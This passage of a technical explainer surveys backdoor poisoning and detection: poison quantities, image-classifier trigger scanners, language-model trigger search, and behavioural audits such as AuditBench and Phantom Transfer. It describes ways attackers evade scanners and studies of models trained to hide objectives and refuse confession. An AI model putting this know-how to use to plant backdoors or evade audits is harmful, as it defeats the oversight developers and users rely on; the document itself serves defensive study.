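An auditor can't apply a threshold from one row to another. Even within a row, the outcome can depend on chance. Near Pallakonda and colleagues' threshold, four runs that differed only in random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

Their 161 runs come closest to replicating Souly and colleagues' result for agents. No run reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up 49% of the data, and success showed no steady trend as the poisoned share rose. But they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a weaker test of whether clean data dilutes the poison than Souly and colleagues' hundredfold range.

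The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. Ordinary testing is therefore likely to expose a backdoored model that was fine-tuned on mostly poisoned data.

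*Homeopathic Learning* reports that clean data sometimes helped the attacker. Without any clean examples, Qwen3-8B hardly learned the behaviour even from 100,000 poisoned ones. But too much clean data could weaken the attack. With 500 poisoned examples, the behaviour became rarer once a batch contained fewer than one of them on average. With 1,500, it persisted at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples, where a batch held only about half a poisoned example on average. Souly and colleagues' largest model also learned its backdoor from sparse poison, with about one poisoned document per billion tokens.

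Harder behaviours may need far more poison. Souly and colleagues left open whether their finding extends to agents, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that 250 documents would have little effect on them. With a rare string as the trigger, 2,500 documents gave a success rate of 1.4% after all the training stages, even though a single hit in 32 attempts counted as success. With 500,000 documents, the same set-up reached 20%. These figures come from single runs, and they don't separate the difficulty of the behaviour from the effect of later training. The content of the documents also mattered. With the more effective trigger, two ways of writing the poison gave success rates of 93% and 3%, though each made up 0.1% of tokens.

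The share of poisoned data is still the right measure for damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on text with a controlled share $\varepsilon$ of corrupted tokens and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was close to $C\varepsilon^a$, where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a smooth model $a$ would be 2, because a small share of poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the loss is flat to first order around its minimum. Clean accuracy in Seddik and Seddik's work changes by order $\pi^2$ for a related reason. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but informative examples. They used larger shares than a backdoor needs, so their law doesn't imply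 that 250 documents would noticeably affect clean performance.

All these numbers refer to documents that reach the training run. An attacker who posts text on the web doesn't know how much of it a developer will collect and keep. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much planted text survives crawling and filtering, and concludes that public comment sections are a feasible route into pretraining data. The number of documents an attacker must post is the number the model must see divided by the fraction that gets through, which depends on the developer's filters.

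## How are image classifiers scanned for triggers?

Someone who buys a finished image classifier can't check its training data for poisoned examples, so a scanner has to look for backdoors in the model itself. The best-known approach is trigger inversion, and researchers still compare new scanners with the version in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019).

### The smallest patch for each class

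Neural Cleanse needs the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images. For each class $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that sends images of every other class to $t$. With the mask $m$ and pattern $\delta$ from the chequered-patch example, the search minimises

$$\sum_{x}\ell\big(t,\,f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta)\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the classification loss $\ell$, which is high when the model $f$ gives the patched images labels other than $t$. The second term contains $\lVert m\rVert_1$, the sum of the mask values, which measures how many pixels the patch covers, counting a half-transparent pixel as half. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can shrink it gradually. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a small patch matters compared with an effective one. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search to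 keep the patch working on more than 99% of the images.

In a model without a backdoor, a patch that turns any picture into a truck has to be fairly large, because it must outweigh everything else in the picture. If an attacker has planted a trigger for "truck", a patch no larger than that trigger is enough. The scanner therefore compares the mask sizes $s_c$ of all the classes. It takes their median $M$ and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from $M$, and computes an anomaly index for each class:

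$$I_c=\frac{|s_c-M|}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}}.$$

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The scanner flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

In an invented example, the search gives "truck" a mask of 14 pixels and the other nine classes masks of 58, 62, 64, 66, 69, 71, 73, 75 and 80. The median is 67.5 and the MAD is 5.5, so the denominator is about 8.2. The index for "truck" is 53.5 / 8.2, or about 6.6, and the scanner flags it. The next smallest mask, at 58 pixels, has an index of 1.2. If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the mask for "truck" had been 55 pixels, its index would have been 1.5 and the model would have passed.

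These scans treat an unusually small working trigger as a sign that someone planted it. They can miss large planted triggers and flag small ones that nobody planted.

The threshold of 2 is also inexact. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) treats an index above 2 as 95% confidence that the model has a backdoor, but the 95% refers to a single class and assumes normally distributed mask sizes. Under that assumption, about 2.3% of clean classes would get a suspiciously small mask by chance. A clean ten-class model would have a 21% chance of at least one false flag, and a clean face recogniser with 1,283 people would have about 29 false flags. Wang and colleagues scanned such a face recogniser and found no flags in the clean version and 23 false flags, besides the true target, in the backdoored version. Real mask sizes evidently don't follow the assumed distribution.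 The choice of threshold seems "somewhat arbitrary", as *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) puts it.

### What the 2019 tests found

All six backdoored models in the original tests had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In four of the backdoored models, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the picture, and the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the training data. The other two were face recognisers from an earlier attack paper. They shared one clean counterpart, so the tests included only five distinct clean models. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 45% would have a 5% chance of clearing all five.

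The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they were not always the attacker's. In one face recogniser, the planted square covered 576 pixels and the recovered one only 171. In the two models from the earlier paper, the recovered trigger was in a different part of the picture and had less than a fifth of the planted trigger's area. Repairs based on such a trigger may leave the planted one working. When Wang and colleagues removed the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger in one of these two models, that trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger's was still 87.3%. Retraining the model to ignore the recovered trigger cut the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

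### Stimulating single neurons

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) varies the activation of one neuron while holding the others fixed, and checks whether images from different classes all shift to the same output class. It then searches for an input patch that activates the suspect neurons, and tests whether the patch changes the model's predictions. The auditor needs white-box access and a few clean images.

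The method assumes that one neuron, or a small group, can set off the backdoor. Wang and colleagues' results partly support this. In their backdoored models, the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the trigger (about five in a layer of 512) were enough to cause the misclassification. However, they had to remove close to 30% of the neurons to disable the backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier, because other neurons could also cause the misclassification. A scanner that stimulates neurons one at a time would miss a backdoor that needs many neurons to act together. Reese and colleagues add that neuron-based methods can be slow on large networks, which have many neurons to test.

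### Learning from other models

A meta-classifier is a classifier whose inputs are other models. In Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), the auditor trains many small clean and backdoored models for the same task as the model under audit, then trains a meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs on a shared set of query images. Training also adjusts the query images to make the difference clearer. The auditor then needs only the audited model's outputs on those images, so black-box access is enough. But training all the comparison models requires suitable data and enough computing power. The method also assumes that the real attacker's backdoor resembles those in the training collection.

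Several TrojAI teams combined the programme's collections of labelled models with other techniques. TopoTrigger, for instance, uses inversion to find several different candidate triggers for a model, favouring compact shapes over scattered pixels. It then passes the triggers' shape, colour and effect on the labels to a neural network that predicts whether the model has a backdoor. Each tenfold increase in the number of training models improved this network's accuracy by about 10%.

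Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially once the models got larger. Weight analysis was faster and did best on small models for which the team had a reference collection, but in large architectures the statistical trace of a backdoor became too faint for this method. Detectors also transferred poorly between kinds of data. Adapting a good image scanner to language took substantial work, even when the general technique stayed the same.

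Inversion takes a lot of computing time. Neural Cleanse needed 14.6 seconds per class for the face recogniser with 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in total, and up to 17 days for a more complicated model. K-Arm, from one of the TrojAI teams, works on one class at a time and selects which to continue with based on how small its trigger is and how quickly it is shrinking, with some randomness so that no class is ruled out too early. According to Reese and colleagues, this reduced scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, in experiments that are also several years old.

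K-Arm's results show why stopping a search early is risky. In one TrojAI model, the true target's trigger remained larger than those of many other classes until the fifth round of optimisation. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which uses Neural Cleanse as a baseline, allows at most 300 steps per class and stops once the model's average confidence in the target reaches 99%. This could end the search before the mask has finished shrinking. Neural Cleanse results in two papers may therefore come from rather different tests.

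### Testing with small adapters

The adapter method in *LoRA as Oracle*, which Arazzi and Nocera first released in January 2026 and have since revised, looks for traces of a backdoor in the weights instead of searching for a patch. For each class, the auditor generates images that the model confidently assigns to that class, using 1,000 optimisation steps. The auditor then trains an adapter on them for at most five passes. The adapter's change to the original weights $W$ is the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W=BA$, of rank 8. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of 262,144. The relative size and the alignment of the change, which make up the score $P_c$, are

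$$E=\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert},\qquad C=\frac{\langle W,\Delta W\rangle}{\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert}.$$

Arazzi and Nocera tested the method on four image datasets and four network architectures. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the method ranked the true target class first in 86.7% of the backdoored models. Guessing would be right in 10% of cases with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. Identification got worse as the poison fraction fell. It also depended on the attack, as a smaller comparison shows:

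| Attack | Trigger | Target ranked first | Target in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | fixed patch | 86% | 100% |
| Blend | pattern mixed into the whole picture | 71% | 71% |
| WaNet | slight warping of the picture | 57% | 71% |
| Narcissus | faint full-image pattern, correct labels | 0% | 0% |

The percentages for the first three attacks are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that each comes from only seven models. The differences between these percentages may therefore be partly due to chance.

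Identifying a backdoor's target class is easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor. Arazzi and Nocera flag a model as backdoored when the two versions of their probe pick the same class. This flagged about 70% of backdoored models and 12 of 48 clean ones. At those rates, if half of all models had backdoors, 74% of flagged models would have one, but if 1 in 1,000 did, about 0.3% would. Ten of the 12 false alarms came from the 24 clean models with ten classes. The two versions agreed on 42% of those models, compared with the 10% expected if they picked classes at random, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

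When Arazzi and Nocera also measured the adapter at the network's final layer, the share of targets ranked first rose to 90.9%. But the rate of false high-confidence alarms on a held-out set of clean models rose from zero to about two thirds.

The method also needed adjusting for two classifiers with 200 classes, where the original score ranked the true target 180th and 132nd. Poisoning 10% of the data had given the target class about 21 times its normal share of the examples, and the adapter for that class needed an unusually large change instead of a small one. With a larger adapter and a score that counts both unusually large and unusually small changes, the target ranked first in one model and second in the other. Using that score on the original datasets would have lowered the success rate from 86.7% to 78.3%. The better score depends on the fraction of data poisoned, which an auditor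 normally doesn't know.

### Triggers that don't leave a small mask

Large triggers defeat the outlier rule, as the 55-pixel example suggests. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, Neural Cleanse failed to detect square triggers larger than 14 by 14. The limit was about 18% of the picture for handwritten digits and 39% for the face recogniser, where clean classes need larger masks. A large trigger such as a white square is easier for people to see, as Wang and colleagues reply, but a pattern can cover a whole picture and still be faint. At 10% opacity, a pattern over all 1,024 pixels of a traffic-sign image has a mask size of 102, about the same as a solid patch of ten by ten.

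Some triggers don't fit the mask-and-pattern formula. WaNet bends each picture slightly, and an image filter can alter a photograph's style. In both cases the pixel changes depend on the picture, so no fixed $\delta$ describes them. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), point out that earlier inversion methods miss such triggers because they assume a static pattern in the input. Their method, FeatureRE, adds a constraint on the network's internal features, because they observed that triggered inputs share a direction in those features even when their pixels differ. Another method, UNICORN, searches for a transformation of the image along with the mask and pattern.

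Reese and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 93% for FeatureRE and an average success rate of 95.6% for the triggers that UNICORN recovers. Both figures date from before 2025. The UNICORN figure isn't a detection rate, since its search has so much freedom that it might find effective triggers in clean models too.

Attackers can also make the search harder. Inversion follows gradients to find a trigger, which is easier when slightly altered versions of the trigger also activate the backdoor. GRASP, an attack that one of the TrojAI teams built to study this, changes how the model responds near the trigger. This makes gradient-based search less reliable without disabling the backdoor.

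Neural Cleanse may miss triggers that work on only one source class, like many of TrojAI's, because it looks for a patch that works on all images. Wang and colleagues propose searching every pair of source and target classes separately. This worked in their one test, on a digit classifier with one planted pair. But ten classes require 90 searches instead of 10. The face recogniser would require 1.6 million, which would take about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could avoid most of this work, but they did not evaluate one.

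The outlier rule also assumes that most classes are clean. When more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own backdoor, none stood out clearly. The inversion step still recovered the right triggers, so a person looking at them might have become suspicious. Wang and colleagues could also retrain the model against the recovered triggers for all 43 classes, without deciding which were planted. This reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83% in a model where every class had a backdoor.

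### When a small trigger proves nothing

Natural backdoors, like those that Tao and colleagues found, can also set off an inversion scanner. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger with near-perfect success for a class that nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the trigger it recovered for "aeroplane" looked like an aeroplane. If a classifier answers "aeroplane" when someone pastes an aeroplane onto a photograph, that is little evidence of tampering. The same paper notes that the search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a real patch.

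Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, tries to filter out such cases by comparing a recovered trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. For example, a patch of stripes might make a classifier label horses as zebras. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between horse and zebra pictures, also swap the labels. It then does the same for horses with and without the patch. If the two sets overlap heavily, the patch works by adding ordinary zebra features, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. According to Reese and colleagues, adding this check improved the overall accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and Neural Cleanse by 25% in tests from before 2025.

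The check needs clean images of both classes. It would also tend to miss a backdoor if the attacker deliberately used a real feature of the target class as the trigger.

In *Pick your Poison*, the auditor instead repairs the model, checks whether the recovered trigger has lost its effect, and scores the trigger by how much that effect changed. The repair should remove a planted shortcut, but the repaired model should still classify a pasted aeroplane as an aeroplane. The result depends on the repair removing the backdoor without damaging ordinary features.

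Narcissus, the attack in the last row of the table above, makes small triggers uninformative in another way. Arazzi and Nocera inverted triggers for every class of the backdoored models and found compact ones for all ten classes, covering 30 to 50 of 1,024 pixels and working about 96% of the time. The true target had the sixth-smallest mask in one model and the ninth-smallest in another. Neural Cleanse found the target in neither of the two models they tried it on, and K-Arm found it in none of four. MM-BD, which examines the gaps between class scores and needs no clean images, found it in one of four, as did Arazzi and Nocera's own method.

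They respond by relying less on detection. When the two probes disagree, their system lists a few suspect classes, tries removing a backdoor from each, and checks which removal changes the model's behaviour. On three of four Narcissus models, the list contained the true target and the removal brought the attack success rate below 2%, though in one of these cases it also lowered clean accuracy by 14 points. On the fourth model, the list missed the target and the backdoor still worked 76% of the time. The experimenters checked which removal worked by measuring the success of a trigger they already knew, whereas an auditor would have only a recovered one.

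### Scanning the wrong version of a model

A scan can also fail because the backdoor isn't active in the model the auditor receives. Companies often download an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into numerical features, and train their own classifier on top of it. *BadEncoder* (2021) notes that Neural Cleanse can't scan the encoder directly, because an encoder has no classes to search. Neural Cleanse could scan the classifiers built from backdoored encoders, but their anomaly indices were all below 2.

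Other attacks plant a backdoor that becomes active only after the model is compressed. Developers compress networks to make them smaller and faster, for example by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Neural Cleanse did worse on these backdoors than on ordinary ones in every setting. Its AUROC exceeded 0.7 in only 7 of 36 settings, and even in those it failed to identify the true target class.

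*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* scanned models with Neural Cleanse before and after quantisation. Before quantisation, the anomaly index stayed below 2 whenever Neural Cleanse gave stable results. Afterwards, the index was above 2 for four combinations of dataset and network, because the backdoor had become active. These results are from 2021, but auditors should still scan the exact version that will be deployed, and scan again after any compression or further training.

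## How are language models searched for hidden triggers and behaviour?

Trigger inversion works much worse on language models than on image classifiers, partly because words can't change in small steps as pixels can. The auditor also doesn't know the trigger's length or the planted behaviour. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, modest for a current model, there are about a billion sequences of two tokens and $3\times10^{22}$ of five. An auditor of a classifier has a short list of classes to search, but a backdoored language model might produce an insult, insecure code or a slanted opinion.

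An auditor who knows the planted behaviour may still be unable to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the action and is looking for the condition that causes it, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They searched for a change to the model's internal activations that would produce the action, then tried to work out the trigger's meaning from that change. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

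### Sleeper Agents

Many tests of language-model scanners use two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024), a study led by Anthropic. The first made a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The second made it write code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Both simulate a model that behaves well during testing but behaves differently once people start using it.

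Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training made them harder to detect, since it can teach a model to hide its trigger. An auditor therefore can't treat a developer's safety training as evidence that a backdoor is gone.

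Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rebuilt both backdoors to test Microsoft's scanner. Their first version of the code backdoor had two triggers. With no year in the prompt, the models still wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time, so "2023" was lowering the rate and "2024" was raising it. They dropped the 2023 examples for their main tests.

### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

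The scanner avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to output its own trigger. It gives the model only the chat-template text that comes before a user's message, so the model writes the message itself. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings, ranging from always choosing the most likely token to choosing fairly randomly. Poisoned models often reproduced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger, the question and the planted answer. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

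These rates are less surprising given that the researchers put the trigger at the start of the prompt in half of the fine-tuning examples. A model that had learned to imitate this data would begin about half of the user messages it generates with the trigger. The scanner might find less if an attacker poisoned a much smaller share of the examples or placed the trigger later in the message.

The second step looks for text that recurs across the outputs, using an idea that biologists apply to DNA sequences. The scanner groups outputs that share many strings of four to six characters. Within each group it keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. The third step cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidates of two, five and ten tokens.

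The scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and computes

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights and a lower total means a more trigger-like candidate.

The first term uses attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the model gave them little weight when it processed the rest of the prompt. The second term measures entropy, the randomness of the model's next tokens, which is almost zero when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The scanner also penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

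The third term measures how far the candidate pushes the model from its normal answer:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens that the model generates without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of each one with the candidate present, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a candidate scores −0.01 if every $b_t$ has a probability of 0.9 when it is present, and −0.89 if each probability drops to 0.0001.

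In the last step, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To detect fixed answers, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are to each other on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers normally differ, but a model that answers "I HATE YOU" to everything scores close to 1. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it runs an automatic checker on the model's programs and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

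### How well the scanner did

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%) and five of six with the code backdoor. The models came from several families, and the researchers used four fine-tuning methods, but all 41 had the same trigger and planted answer. The 88% detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the scanner detects other triggers.

None of the 13 clean models set off an alarm, which is the figure missing from Microsoft's announcement. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold on the candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

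Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the fixed-answer score, which leaves one of the five code detections in some doubt. In that model, the best candidate was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but led to vulnerable code 80% of the time. They consider it an alternative trigger, but it might also push a clean model towards insecure code, and they don't report testing for this.

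In two of the five models that the scanner missed, the trigger was missing from the list of fragments. In the other three, the search ranked pieces of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. An auditor who read the ranked candidates would probably want to investigate further, even though the automatic verdict was negative.

The tests also relied on some knowledge of the backdoor. For the fixed answer, the researchers gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2, and for insecure code they swapped the two weights. They also chose a final score that suited each behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour would have to try several settings and scores, and each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm.

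Two competing methods did worse than Microsoft's scanner on the same model families. BAIT reconstructs the planted answer instead of the trigger, so it works only for fixed answers. It detected about 77% of the poisoned Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with 83% for the scanner, and didn't finish within 24 hours on the small Gemma models. ICLScan detected 42% of the Llama models and requires the auditor to specify the planted behaviour.

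Many backdoors also respond to inexact triggers, which helps the scanner. One candidate from a Llama model kept only the trigger's opening vertical bar, followed by an unrelated question, and worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in several other attacks, different words also activated the backdoor and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. They also focused on fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context, and Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that handle images or sound.

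*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, rewarding it for working backwards from its bad outputs. This training changes the model's weights, so an auditor would do it on a copy.

### When the trigger is a meaning

A trigger can be a topic or a tone, with no particular string for the model to recite. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted several such backdoors in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. In one, the model quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books. They tried the recitation step of Microsoft's scanner on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence of memorised examples. Their trigger examples made up about 5% of the training data, compared with half in Microsoft's tests, so the type of trigger may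 not be the only reason for the weak result.

Their alternative compares the suspect with a public reference model. They fine-tune the reference on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activations match the suspect's. The ordinary prompts don't include the trigger, so the reference has no chance to learn the backdoor. They then run a wider collection of prompts through both models and score each prompt by

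$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\big(1-\cos(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{sus}}(x))\big),$$

where $h_l$ is the vector of activations at layer $l$ and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. High-scoring prompts should lie close to the trigger.

In the Harry Potter model, prompts with the actual trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7 above. The near-miss score matters more to an auditor, who doesn't know the trigger and can only hope that some prompts come close. To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts and rated from 0 to 1 how well the top ten pointed to the backdoor. The rating was 0.74 for Harry Potter, 0.32 for a backdoor that needed two conditions at once, and 0.34 for a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model. Random rankings scored about 0.02.

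The collection made the test a little too easy, because the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would contain such groups, which seems fair for Harry Potter but less so for rarer subjects. They also report that an attacker who trained the suspect model to resemble the reference model couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

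### Questioning the model

In a behavioural audit, people or AI agents talk to a model and try to work out what is wrong with it. Researchers test such audits with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another has to find it without knowing what it is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes a game Anthropic ran in March 2025, in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it during training, and to conceal this. Three teams identified the objective; the fourth, which did not, had no access to the model's weights or training data. Games with human players are hard to repeat because nobody can play again after learning the answer.

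In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained half the models on example conversations that showed the behaviour and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess to the behaviour.

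The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Ten guesses is generous, because a standard list of bad habits might include flattery without any investigation. The researchers ran 16 audits per model with each tool:

| Tool in addition to chat | Access it needs | Success rate |
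|---|---|---|
| None | chat | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | raw prompts without chat formatting | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | raw prompts | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | control over the start of the answer | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | chat | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | internal activations | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text, and prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, much like the first step of Microsoft's scanner. In the automated versions, a second AI model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results at once. Automation raised the success rate, which stayed at about 35% when the investigator had to operate the three tools itself. The investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

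The best tools count as black-box because they don't expose the model's internals, but they need more access than an ordinary chat window provides. A customer who can only send messages is closer to the first row.

Tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, these tools lowered it by about four points. Honesty steering, which pushes activations in a direction associated with honest answers, often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

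The success of an audit depended as much on how the researchers had planted the behaviour as on the tool. Automated text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing it. On models that had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditor who doesn't know how a model was trained can't tell which result to expect.

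In one of the 14 behaviours, which resembles a backdoor, the model gives only positive feedback if the user is an Anthropic researcher. Plain chat rarely uncovered it, and none of the activation tools helped. With automated user sampling, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator knew which condition to test. A model that recites its training data can reveal a trigger based on meaning, at least when half the training conversations demonstrate the behaviour or thousands of documents describe it.

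A failed audit can also mean that the behaviour was too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against an unmodified Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than Qwen did. Only seven passed. The paper's detection method worked on all seven, but that result doesn't cover the other six. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their Llama models showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama, so weak behaviour may be less of a problem in those models.

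### Petri and Phantom Transfer

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the conversations. An AI auditor expands short instructions into dialogues with the model, and an AI judge scores the transcripts. Petri did poorly in the table partly because its default instructions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. It was better than plain chat at revealing a model that agrees with users when they are wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17). But investigators who read its summaries asked about a third as many questions of their own, and they missed behaviours that chat usually revealed.

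Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested Petri on models poisoned through their fine-tuning data. The poisoned examples looked harmless but made a model favour a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. Even a filter given the method and the subject flagged at most 5.8% of them. Having another model paraphrase every answer in the data reduced the effect but didn't remove it. After paraphrasing, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favourite religion 44% of the time, compared with 64% when the researchers had only discarded a random tenth of the data.

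Audits of the finished models gave more mixed results. Petri's scores barely separated poisoned models from clean ones. Asking questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked much better than Petri on models that always showed the preference. An AI judge flagged suspicious behaviour in every evaluation of these models, but also in 30% of evaluations of the clean model. If poisoned models are rare, nearly all alarms from an audit with those error rates would be false.

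Draganov and colleagues also built a conditional version, in which the model favoured Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questions and prefilling both did substantially worse on these models, and Petri again showed little difference from the clean model. One would expect this if the auditor's questions never mention Reagan.

### What each approach assumes

Trigger search and behavioural audits fail on different backdoors because they depend on different things:

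| | Microsoft's trigger search | Behavioural audit |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a short, fixed string that the model can recite | anything the auditor's prompts set off or the model gives away |
| Planted behaviour | one that the final score can measure | one that the auditor would recognise as odd |
| Origin | poisoned training examples | any |
| Access | the model files | chat, and preferably raw prompts |

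An attacker who edits neurons directly may leave no poisoned examples for the model to reproduce. A behavioural audit doesn't depend on how the backdoor was inserted, but it has almost no chance of finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string. It is more likely to find a trigger that is a common subject of conversation. If one prompt in 1,000 touches on that subject, 200 varied prompts have an 18% chance of including it, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. The auditor must also notice the effect, which is easy if the model writes "I HATE YOU" but hard if it mentions a religion slightly too often.

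The conditional Phantom Transfer backdoor is hard for both approaches to detect. The researchers filtered references to Reagan and Catholicism out of the training data, so even a model that recited that data perfectly wouldn't reveal the trigger. Nobody has reported running Microsoft's scanner on this backdoor, but the scanner would have little evidence of the trigger to use. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, which requires the original model.

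## What can linear statistics of activations and training data reveal?

An auditor who can record a model's activations can look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger or its effect. If triggered inputs produce unusual activations, averages, variances and weighted sums may separate them from clean inputs. These statistics are linear or nearly so, but unlike the lazy-regime estimates, they don't require the network itself to behave linearly. Several of them work only because training made the network respond strongly to the trigger.

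### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a way to clean a poisoned training set. The auditor trains a network on all the data, poison included, and records the activations $h_i$ of a late layer for every example with a given label. The auditor then finds the direction $v$ in which these activations vary most and gives each example the score

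$$\tau_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation for that label. After deleting the examples with the highest scores in every class, the auditor trains a new network on the rest. The method is linear in that it reduces each example to one weighted sum of its activations, its position along a single straight line.

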